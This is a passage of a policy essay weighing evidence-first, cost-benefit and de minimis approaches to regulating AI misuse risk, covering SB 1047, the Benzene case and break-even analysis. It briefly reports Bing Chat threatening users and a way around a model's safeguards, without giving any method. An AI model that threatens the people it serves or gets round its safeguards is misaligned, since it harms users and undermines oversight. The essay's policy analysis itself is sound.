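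State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He did not dispute that he owed some evidence. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with biological and other weapons as a potential threat from their models, and he quoted experts who had tested models and thought them close to dangerous. None of this evidence measured uplift. Wiener and Lofgren therefore disagreed partly about what counts as evidence, since he relied on expert judgment and developers' admissions and she wanted something closer to demonstrated harm.

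Wiener responded to Lofgren's complaint about the missing tests by saying that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) later examined a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI and found that most of what the framework needed to work, including measurement methods and threshold definitions, did not yet exist. That finding partly supports both of them. Lofgren's complaint still had force after nearly two years, but waiting for the tests would have meant nearly two years without a law.

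Lofgren also warned that companies might leave California or withhold models from it, and that developers would stop publishing open models for fear of liability. Wiener replied that opponents of the state's privacy law had also predicted an exodus and had been wrong. He added that the requirement to be able to shut down a model applied only while the developer still possessed it.

The argument that restrictions have certain costs and uncertain benefits fits some costs better than others. A company can be fairly sure it will have to pay for tests and lawyers, but the larger loss that opponents feared, less innovation, was also a forecast. Kapoor and colleagues, who think open models have significant benefits, acknowledged that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented. It is not obvious why conjecture about lost innovation should be enough to defeat a restriction if conjecture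 about misuse is not enough to justify one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science," and Lofgren commended the decision (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). But Newsom also wrote that the state should adopt safety protocols and should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would burden large models doing harmless work and miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He was objecting in part that the bill protected people too little, so the veto is a less clear example of the evidence-first position than people on either side have suggested.

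In a California State Senate press release, Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and complained that the veto message called the risks urgent while asking for caution. *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reported that Newsom turned to researchers for advice. One was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-wrote the call for evidence-based policy with Bommasani.

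### The Benzene case

The evidence-first position has a legal precedent in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that would have cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, and OSHA reasoned that lower exposures would cause fewer deaths, but still some. It acknowledged that it had no empirical evidence of deaths at 10 parts per million.

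Justice Stevens read the statute as requiring workplaces to be safe, and argued that "safe" does not mean free of risk. People drive cars and breathe city air without thinking either unsafe. He also worried that OSHA's reasoning would let the agency impose enormous costs for little discernible benefit. A government list named 2,415 substances that might cause cancer at work, and each could be treated as dangerous at any dose until industry proved otherwise. He therefore required OSHA to show a significant risk before regulating.

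Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause fatal cancer would clearly not be significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapor containing benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and do something about it. He left the agency to judge risks between those odds, which differ by a factor of a million, and wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket."

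The benzene figures fell in the gap. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is at most about 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Stevens faulted OSHA for never deciding whether that risk was significant, and he did not decide it himself.

A forecast of AI misuse can imply a risk of similar size. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 1 percent of the population (both numbers are invented). Each person's added risk of death is then 1 in 100,000 a year, close to the industry's figure for benzene, though it would fall on everyone rather than on 30,000 workers. The comparison depends on the 1 in 1,000 chance, which nobody has measured.

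The Benzene case can be cited for the evidence-first position, but it also gave the agency a lot of room to act on imperfect evidence. Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and did not have to wait for deaths. It could use cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers, as long as reputable scientific thought supported them. Justice Powell, who joined most of the opinion, added that when nobody could reasonably quantify the risk, the agency could rely on the weight of expert opinion. Casado's test has no such allowance. Wiener's evidence was largely expert opinion, so it would have been admissible under Powell's approach, whether or not it was strong enough.

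The case was also close. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* records that Justice Marshall and three colleagues dissented from the plurality's reading of both the evidence and the statute. Marshall feared that the decision would force the agency either to wait for deaths or to present a guess as a finding. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote, but on the ground that Congress should have made the choice itself. The plurality was interpreting one statute, so the decision doesn't settle where a legislature should place the burden of proof for AI.

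### Whether the evidence is biased

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the most direct reply to the evidence-first position in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but object that the evidence available at any time is a skewed sample, so a government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will systematically neglect some risks.

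Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it.

Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can check fairly easily whether a model will state a prejudice openly, but the subtler associations it has learned are much harder to detect. Casper and colleagues also cite work finding that many AI safety tests mostly track how capable a model is in general.

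A record without accidents can mislead as well. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of those successes. An approach that relies on past cases will miss a kind of disaster that has never happened before.

Biological misuse fits this description well. Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, AI-assisted attacks have no track record, and companies hold much of the relevant data. So even a large risk might leave little public evidence, and an official can infer less from the lack of evidence than they could for a risk that is easy to study.

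But this argument shows only that the risk could be larger than the evidence suggests. Bias may also exaggerate the risk, since a large company could benefit from alarm that leads to rules its smaller rivals can't afford. Casado worries about this kind of regulatory capture.

Casper and colleagues also raise conflicts of interest, reporting that five of the seventeen researchers who called for evidence-based policy had industry ties that their article did not disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. A note about some authors' unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. At a conference covered by Fortune (2024), Casado said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should be a voice in the debate without driving it.

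A person's interest in the outcome is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't refute the argument. The 2024 call also included a request for more transparency from AI companies, which people who only wanted to protect those companies would be unlikely to make.

### How well the tobacco comparison holds

According to Casper and colleagues, industries have repeatedly tried to delay regulation by demanding more evidence, including on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed statements that call for restraint on the grounds that the evidence is too weak, and invite readers to guess which concern AI. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from Lofgren and other members of Congress on SB 1047.

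Calls for more evidence of AI risk do resemble the tobacco industry's, but people also ask for more evidence when the evidence is weak. By 1965 researchers had years of data comparing smokers with nonsmokers, and in 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies were disputing the cause of deaths that had already happened. The dispute over AI and biological weapons involves no such deaths, and someone who asks for evidence may simply not have seen any.

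The tobacco case is good evidence about motives, because it shows that an industry can call for more research as a way to delay and can fund research that helps it do so. It does not support the claim that AI misuse is a serious risk.

The ozone layer is a closer comparison. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and how the prediction led people to look for it. An official who considered only observed harm would have had no reason to fund the measurements. However, the ozone forecast came from chemistry that laboratories could check. A forecast of biological misuse depends partly on what models can do, which laboratories can also check, and partly on what unidentified attackers will decide to do.

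Both sides also choose their examples. Casper and colleagues list warnings that came true, and Casado lists warnings that didn't. Neither has counted all the serious warnings about new technologies to see what share were right, and without that count the historical cases can't tell anyone how much to trust the next one. (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who each worked on some of the evidence-first papers, go further and doubt that estimates of the most extreme AI risks mean anything at all.)

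### Limits on what developers do and duties to report it

More constructively, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, mostly by requiring them to test, document and report. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the package is a process rule.

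They argue that missing evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but is a reason to adopt a process rule such as a reporting requirement. A ban helps only if the danger is real, so officials who don't know whether it is may be giving up a useful product for nothing. A reporting rule helps officials learn about the danger, and they have the most to learn when they know the least. If the reports show no danger, the loss is some paperwork and staff time.

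The same reasoning addresses part of Newsom's complaint about size thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues had also noted that there was no solid evidence behind the thresholds in existing policies, which are based on the computing power used to train a model. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor guide to danger and would want something better before a government banned a model. But they think it is good enough for a rule that only requires registration, because including a harmless model would only mean that someone fills in an unnecessary form.

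They propose fifteen goals for regulation. Developers would register their most advanced systems with a government body, assess the risks, and have an independent party assess them too. They would monitor how people use the systems after release and report serious incidents. Governments would protect employees who report violations. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a company with unusually thin records would have to explain why. By the paper's count, the United States had fully met one of the fifteen goals as of February 2025, because it had a government institute for AI safety.

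Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies about employees who write down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help a plaintiff in court. Sachs found the same strategic ignorance among chemical manufacturers. If developers must assess their models and keep the results, they can no longer protect themselves by remaining ignorant of the dangers.

The evidence-first position requires critics to show marginal risk, but they may be unable to do so, however large the risk is, if the developer holds the model, the usage records and the test results. Process rules would narrow this gap by requiring the developer to produce evidence, while those who want a restriction would still have to persuade. Anyone who wants policy to follow evidence has good reason to support such rules.

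One of the two objections Casper and colleagues consider is cost. They reply that documentation costs much less than substantive limits, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed publicly to the most burdensome items, such as risk assessments. This reply is persuasive for those three companies but less so for small developers, unless the threshold exempts them.

The other objection is that reporting rules are a first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that this happens. But they argue that if reports lead to a ban, it will be because the reports persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses. Their reply depends on officials reading the evidence fairly. Someone who expects officials to seize on any alarming test result will not be reassured, but the same distrust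 would also be a reason not to let them judge marginal risk.

The two kinds of rule are also harder to separate than the food example suggests. SB 1047's duty to test a model for catastrophic abilities looks like a process rule, but its duty to take reasonable steps against those abilities is closer to a substantive one, because it could stop a developer from releasing a model unchanged. Process rules also don't prevent an attack in the meantime. If the forecast about biological weapons is right and the danger is near, even good reports might record the danger only after it has arrived.

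### How far the two camps agree on transparency

Little disagreement remains among the academics. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyze risk and that a registry of capable models might help too, but they left open what regulators should require. By July 2025 all seventeen of them, and three others, were recommending that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to the public as well as to officials. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, and they acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty to hold off regulation, one of Casper and colleagues' main points.

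Investors have changed their position less. In April 2025, Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* reported that a16z opposed mandatory disclosure because compliance would be "extraordinarily expensive" for startups and might violate the First Amendment's protection of commercial speech. The firm proposed that developers of base models provide a fact sheet instead. That is still a process rule, so the disagreement was over how much disclosure a government may require. Later, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* argued that Congress should design a federal framework that protects people from AI-related harms while safeguarding innovation and competition.

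The firm's stake in open models has not changed. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect open models to become the cornerstone of AI development by startups and researchers. If they are right, mistakenly restricting these models would do more harm now than in 2024.

Legislators have mostly settled on process rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared US state bills with rules abroad. It found the same requirements recurring, including a written safety framework, its public disclosure (often with parts removed), and an assessment of the model's risks. Newsom signed a law along these lines in September 2025, a year after the veto.

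People who agree on reporting still disagree about when a government may go further. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that in June 2026 Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model. The White House then placed Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models because the rule was too complex to comply with. The article in Transformer objected that the government had published neither a technical finding nor a threshold that the models had crossed, and that nobody could contest the decision or have it independently reviewed. This is an evidence-first complaint, but Casper and colleagues' reasoning also supports it, because they defend acting on thin evidence only for process rules, and the export controls were a substantive restriction.

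## The cost-benefit position: act when the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost

Under the cost-benefit position, neither the developer nor its critics start with the burden of proof. A decision-maker estimates how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what a safeguard would cost, and adopts the safeguard if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Evidence that is too weak to justify banning a model might therefore still justify adding a cheap filter to it.

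On this view, Hong and colleagues' null result would lower the estimated probability of harm but might not change the decision.

### How the threshold follows from the costs

The threshold depends on the relative cost of a false positive and a false negative, just as a court's standard of proof can. Suppose a government would lose *C* by restricting a harmless model and *L* by leaving a dangerous one alone, and *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous. Restriction is the cheaper choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

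*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

*L* has to be a net figure because a safeguard usually costs money even when it turns out to be necessary. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* either way and completely prevents a harm of size *H*. The net loss from wrongly omitting it is then *L* = *H* − *C*, and the threshold simplifies to *C*/*H*. Most safeguards remove only a fraction *r* of the risk, and these are worth having when *prH* > *C*.

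*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) derives the same kind of threshold for legal decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a nuclear plant or approving a drug. The paper compares these decisions to medical ones. If a patient has a 30 percent chance of having a disease, the decision to operate depends on how much surgery would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one. A court that asked only whether the disease was more likely than not would refuse the operation regardless of that benefit and harm.

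Kaplow also separates the strength of new evidence from what people believed beforehand. He measures strength by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often one would see this evidence if the activity were harmful than if it were harmless. In the notation above, the government should restrict the activity when

likelihood ratio > (prior odds that it is harmless) × (*C* / *L*).

In one of his examples, the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient is healthy, and an uninformative test has a likelihood ratio of 1. But needless treatment would do only a hundredth as much harm as treatment would do good if the patient were sick. The right-hand side is 0.04, which is below 1, so the doctor should treat. In another example, an activity is 80 percent likely to be harmful, but a mistaken ban would do 100 times as much harm as a correct ban would do good. The right-hand side is then 25, so even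 evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 does not justify a ban.

An evidence-first advocate would resist the doctor's decision to act when the test has shown nothing, and anyone who wants the proponent of an activity to prove it safe would be troubled that the probably harmful activity continues.

A null result from a trial has a likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a regulator initially puts the chance that a model gives attackers meaningful help at 10 percent, and that a null result is half as likely if the model gives such help as if it doesn't. The null result then lowers the odds from 1:9 to 1:18, or a probability of about 5 percent. The regulator should still require a safeguard whose threshold is 1 percent, but no longer one whose threshold is 8 percent.

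The decision depends heavily on the starting odds. Two people who start at 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 can agree about everything in the trial and still disagree about the safeguard, and the formula doesn't determine which starting point is right. A government that adopts "probably harmless" as its official starting point in effect puts a burden on the critics. The formula also doesn't determine who should do the research. A developer can still gain by withholding bad test results, so a government that relies on cost-benefit analysis may need to make developers produce evidence, even though nobody has a standing duty to persuade.

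Rules also change what people do before any decision. In *Burden of Proof* (2011), Kaplow describes a trade-off between deterring harmful acts and chilling useful ones. A developer who expects strict rules might invest more in safety, or might never build a useful model. That second loss belongs in *C*, although it is hard to observe because the model doesn't exist. (The formula also treats the choice as final, whereas a regulator who can wait for better information should count the value of waiting.)

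### Break-even analysis

Often nobody knows the probability *p*. Analysts can still use break-even analysis to calculate how much risk a measure must remove to be worth its cost, and then judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and is meant to prevent an attack that would cause $1 trillion in losses. Dividing the cost by the loss gives 1 in 10,000. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the annual probability of the attack by more than that. Other costs and losses give other thresholds:

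| Annual cost of the safeguard | $10 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To justify its cost, a $100 million safeguard against a $1 trillion attack must lower the annual probability of the attack by at least 1 in 10,000 in absolute terms, so the probability must be at least that high to begin with. If it is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard must remove at least a tenth of the risk. If it is 1 in 100,000, even a perfect safeguard costs more than the expected harm it prevents.

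With 20 would-be attackers a year, the $100 million safeguard has to lower their average chance of success by only 5 in a million to justify its cost. That effect is again far too small for a trial like Hong and colleagues' to detect.

U.S. agencies have used break-even analysis for security rules because they usually have to justify regulations by costs and benefits but cannot say how likely an attack is. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) applied it to a proposed rule on the documents people from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere must show when they enter the United States by land. They estimated terrorism losses with a model built for insurers, which covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets and uses expert judgment for probabilities and physical simulations for damage.

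The estimated loss from terrorism was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, and the document rule would break even if it reduced that loss by 7 to 13 percent. If the true loss was half as large, the rule would have to reduce it by 14 to 26 percent to break even. The insurers' model left out losses such as damage to government property and indirect harm to the economy. Including them would have made the rule easier to justify.

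LaTourrette and Willis acknowledge that a break-even figure shows what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it will. Someone still has to judge whether checking documents at the border could plausibly prevent a tenth of terrorism losses. A Mercatus Center review found the same gap in the analysis of an aircraft security rule. The Transportation Security Administration had calculated break-even figures for four attack scenarios, and the reviewers gave it four points out of five for its handling of uncertainty. They gave it zero for evidence that the theory behind the rule was right, because the agency offered no evidence that earlier aircraft rules had worked.

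The White House budget office revised the general federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis in November 2023, then rescinded the revision in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, according to Susan Dudley of George Washington University.

### A sceptical use of the method

The most damaging use of break-even analysis has been against security spending. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, examined the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending by 2009, compared with before the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assumed, generously, that this money removed 45 percent of the risk from terrorism, and that older measures and a more alert public removed another 50 percent. The number of otherwise successful attacks per year needed to justify the spending is then

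$75 billion / (loss per attack × 0.45).

For attacks that cause $100 million in damage, a high estimate for something like the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, the spending would break even at 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. For attacks as costly as the 2005 London bombings, the break-even rate is about 33 a year. It falls to about one a year for attacks as costly as September 11, and to one every 30 years for a $5 trillion nuclear explosion in Manhattan.

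Mueller and Stewart argue that officials avoided this arithmetic by concentrating on the worst case and neglecting its probability. The Department of Homeland Security sometimes gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two. A target that nobody would attack could therefore rank above one that terrorists were certain to hit.

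Their conclusion depends heavily on the $75 billion. If a $100 million safeguard also removed 45 percent of the risk of a $5 trillion attack, it would break even if such an attack would otherwise happen once every 22,500 years. So someone can accept everything in their article and still favor inexpensive safeguards on AI models. They also allow that particular security measures may be worthwhile even though the total spending was not, and they say that people who fear nuclear terrorism should spend on preventing it. The same reasoning would favor a narrow filter on dangerous biology over broad limits on what a model can do.

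They rely on the historical record, which put an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about 1 in 3.5 million a year, and they expect anyone who predicts much worse to explain why terrorists would suddenly become more capable. This expectation puts a burden of proof on the forecaster that the cost-benefit formula itself does not. The demand is reasonable, and people who worry about AI misuse answer that AI may soon give attackers expert advice they never had before. Uplift trials are meant to test whether that is true.

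### What an AI safeguard costs

Security measures, including AI safeguards, have some costs that are easy to miss. Mueller and Stewart's $75 billion figure excludes the time passengers lost in airport screening, which they valued at $10 billion in 2009. It also excludes the estimated 500 extra road deaths a year that resulted from some travelers avoiding the airport and driving, which is more dangerous than flying.

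A filter that blocks dangerous questions will also refuse some legitimate research. Suppose biologists ask a model 50 million legitimate questions a year, and each wrongful refusal wastes $50 of someone's time (these numbers are invented). If the filter wrongly refuses 1 question in 1,000, the cost is $2.5 million. If it refuses 1 in 20, the cost is $125 million, and the filter has to prevent 50 times as much harm to be worth it. Even that total excludes the largest loss, the occasional answer that would have led to a discovery.

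The cost of delaying a model's release depends on whether the delay shortens the time users have the model or only postpones it. If a model is worth $2 billion a year to its users, and a better one will replace it on a fixed date, a one-month delay costs them about $170 million. If they get the same period of use a month later, they lose much less.

The relevant cost of compliance is what a company spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. LaTourrette and Willis calculate a regulation's cost this way, as the difference between having it and not having it. A law that requires risk assessments therefore adds less cost for a large developer that has already promised to do them than for a startup that has not.

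Defensive uses are harder to count because losing them can raise the same risk that a safeguard is meant to lower. For example, Anthropic disclosed software flaws after giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Withholding the model from everyone would have kept it from attackers but also delayed the patches. Analysts should subtract this loss from the harm prevented. If a safeguard cuts the annual probability of a catastrophic attack by 3 in 10,000 but blocks defensive work that would have cut it by 1 in 10,000, the net reduction is 2 in 10,000.

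The larger losses from acting are also forecasts, as they were in the dispute over SB 1047, so an analyst should hold them to the same standard of evidence as forecasts of misuse.

### When nobody knows the probability

One objection is that the formula needs a probability that nobody has. Surveys of experts give estimates for an outbreak caused with AI's help, but experts' guesses are a weak basis for a precise calculation. Break-even analysis doesn't remove the problem, since someone still has to decide whether a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 is realistic.

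Mueller and Stewart answer that people estimate such risks all the time, including the risk of sabotage at nuclear plants. They also note that in 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the annual chance of an attack on it below 1 in 30,000. They argue that if private firms will risk their own money on such an estimate, the government should be able to make one too. But a federal program was covering part of insurers' terrorism losses, which weakens the comparison because the money at stake was partly the government's.

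Economists have long distinguished known odds from situations in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI poses a deeper problem, because nobody can even list all the possible events. Analysts who look only at the past will also tend to assume that the worst event so far is about as bad as things can get.

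Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on the same federal insurance program, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Under the proposal, an agency would write similarly detailed scenarios about AI. In one example, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in subway cars that 5,000 people ride in before the system shuts down. Experienced insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the result and start on another scenario.

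The paper includes a mathematical model of what analysts miss if they skip this exercise. Suppose a scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, so its expected cost is $100 million a year. If there is only a one in four chance that analysts would have thought of it anyway, they leave out an average of $75 million a year. In the model, considering more scenarios improves the estimate of the total.

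This result depends on the assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues recognize that nobody can check this for attacks that haven't happened. If underwriters consistently overestimate vivid dangers, each new scenario adds to the error. The proposed protection is to keep the people who write the scenarios separate from the people who estimate their probability, so that a skeptical underwriter can assign a terrifying scenario a probability near zero.

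Having different experts imagine disasters and estimate their likelihood seems valuable even if the final estimates are poor. If the same experts do both, a government gets only one opinion and can't easily tell whether a high estimate reflects evidence or a good story. Detailed scenarios may also show where to intervene, for instance by watching for unusual orders of laboratory supplies. But the proposal is untested for AI, and published scenarios could give attackers ideas.

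### When the worst case dominates the sum

Even with a full list of scenarios, one rare disaster can outweigh everything else, so the verdict on a whole program can depend on a probability that nobody has measured. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, the $75 billion in extra security spending loses $53 billion a year if the annual chance of a $5 trillion nuclear attack is 1 percent, but gains $38 billion if the chance is 5 percent.

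The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more general version of the problem in his work on climate change. He showed that when people have little data on the worst outcomes, expected losses can grow without limit under common assumptions about how much people mind extreme losses. Whether they do depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a $10 billion attack has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and that each tenfold increase in cost makes an attack one-fifth as likely. A $100 billion attack then has a chance of 1 in 500, a $1 trillion attack 1 in 2,500 and a $10 trillion attack 1 in 12,500. Their expected costs are $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and $800 million a year, so each step up adds more than the last. If each tenfold increase instead made an attack one-twentieth as likely, each step would add half as much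 as the one before, and the total would stay below $200 million a year. There have been far too few large attacks to tell which pattern is right.

One reply is that losses can't really grow forever, because people and their wealth are finite. Analysts can therefore put a ceiling on the loss. But the answer may then depend on the ceiling. In the first pattern, the expected cost is $700 million a year if $1 trillion is the worst possible loss, $1.5 billion if $10 trillion is, and $3.1 billion if $100 trillion is. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed the whole risk would be a waste of money under the lowest ceiling and a bargain under the highest. (Defenders of the de minimis position would cut off the sum at very small probabilities instead.)

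Extreme outcomes can also count against restriction. A model that might help someone start a pandemic might also help researchers stop one, and an analyst who counts only the first possibility will favor restriction too readily. The calculation is still useful, but reporting a single figure without the ceiling used to calculate it hides the most important assumption. It would be more honest to show the result under several ceilings so officials can see where the decision changes.

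Carpenter and colleagues similarly warn regulators against adopting the most restrictive response just because an exercise has produced a doomsday scenario. They want analysts to consider how people would respond to the disaster as well as how it might begin.

### Attackers who adapt

The reduction in risk depends on how attackers respond, though Mueller and Stewart treat it as a fixed percentage. LaTourrette and Willis point out that protecting one target may lead terrorists to choose another, which shifts the risk without reducing it. They therefore used estimates for thousands of possible attacks instead of counting how often the border rule might stop one particular plot.

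For AI, the alternative target is often another model. Suppose a filter stops 80 percent of attempts to get weapons advice from one company's model, but half the people it stops find equally good help from a model they can download. The real reduction is 40 percent, half what the company would estimate from its own data. If the downloaded model is worse, or switching to it takes months, the benefit is equivalent to a reduction of between 40 and 80 percent.

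Analysts can account for attackers switching to another tool by estimating a measure's effect on attacks across all available tools. The estimate depends on who is acting. A company acting alone has to assume that attackers can switch. A government that applied the same rule to every developer would leave attackers fewer alternatives, but it would also impose the cost on every developer, including those whose models were never useful to attackers.

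### Who bears the risk

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Hansson (2000) objects to weighing total benefits against total risks, because officials could then accept almost any danger to one group so long as another group gains enough. He gives the example of a polluting factory. The country as a whole may gain more from it than it loses, but the neighbors bear all the health risk and receive only a small share of the income.

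He finds it strange that this kind of risk analysis prevails alongside a mainstream economics that does not let one person's gain make up for another's loss. That economic theory does not allow anyone to take money from the rich for the poor without the consent of the rich, yet risk analysts will let the rich expose a poor person to danger against her will if the rich benefit enough.

The benefits of an AI model go first to its customers and the company's shareholders, while an engineered pandemic would also kill people who had never used a computer. Hansson thinks every person has a prima facie right, meaning one that can sometimes be overridden, not to have others put her health or property at risk. Except in unusual cases, he would allow it to be overridden only when the exposure is in that person's own interest. Someone would have to justify exposing each particular person to a risk,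 not just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that analysts are free to report who gains and who loses, or to give more weight to people who gain little. Restrictions also have victims, such as the few patients harmed when a filter that protects everyone slows research on their rare disease. A cost-benefit calculation counts a death the same whether someone caused it or failed to prevent it. Hansson could answer that the right he proposes covers only dangers that other people impose, and that failing to help a patient is not the same as putting her in danger.

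Better estimates won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about ethics. Taken strictly, Hansson's standard would be very hard to apply to AI, because a pandemic could reach nearly everyone and no company can ask the whole world for consent. But a developer could try to show that its model benefits even people who never use it, perhaps through cheaper medicines or earlier warning of outbreaks. Having to show this would return a burden of proof to the developer, even where the total benefits clearly exceeded the total risks.

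## The de minimis position: very small risks may be ignored

Under the de minimis position, a decision-maker may ignore a risk that is small enough, whereas the cost-benefit position requires counting every possible outcome, however unlikely. If an AI model's risk fell below the cut-off, its developer would not have to justify the release, and nobody would have to calculate whether a safeguard was worth its cost.

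The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." Whipple, in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, gives the example of a police officer who lets a driver off for going one mile per hour over the speed limit. Writers disagree about whether a risk counts as small when its probability is low, however bad the outcome would be, or when its expected harm is low. The choice matters for catastrophes, because a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss still has an expected cost of $10 million. The probability version departs further from cost-benefit analysis, which already gives little weight to risks with low expected harm.

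### Reasons to ignore a risk

One reason to ignore very small risks is that attention is limited. Whipple noted in the 1980s that chemists had learned to detect hazardous substances at a few parts per billion or even per trillion, exposures that nobody would have noticed ten years earlier. An agency with a legal duty to regulate such substances may lack the staff to deal with all of them, and a cut-off lets it set the least risky aside. Companies also benefit, because they know what level of risk to aim for. People who test AI models have a similar problem, since spending a month on one unlikely kind of misuse leaves them less time for others.

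Nearly every act carries some remote risk of disaster. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, report a widely accepted view that the principle needs a de minimis cut-off, because without one it would restrict even trivial activities. They think it would be absurd to take precautions against a 1-in-19-billion lifetime risk of cancer from a food additive. So even people who want developers to prove safety will usually accept that some risks are too small to count. They can still disagree about where to set the cut-off and who has to show that a model's risk is below it.

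Without a cut-off, tiny probabilities of vast harm can determine a decision. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if he refuses. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, and the war would kill several billion people. The expected number of deaths from keeping the wallet is then several, so an expected-value calculation favors handing it over. Even if the probability is lower, one can always find more harm to count, such as the survivors' suffering or the people who would never be born. Smith thinks a person may rationally keep the wallet however bad the war would be.

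A forecaster of AI misuse could produce the same effect by combining a speculative probability with a large enough death toll. A ceiling on losses would limit this effect, and a de minimis cut-off would prevent it by removing the scenario from the calculation.

### Where one in a million came from

American regulators who use a cut-off often set it at one in a million. The figure traces back to the Delaney clause, which Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1958 and which was meant to allow no cut-off at all. Under the clause, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose.

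In 1962 Congress made an exception for drugs given to farm animals, such as DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to cattle. It allowed a drug that caused cancer if approved tests found no residue in the meat. But tests kept becoming more sensitive, and could detect smaller and smaller residues. The FDA had to decide how small a residue a test must be able to detect, and it did so by choosing an acceptable level of risk from the residue.

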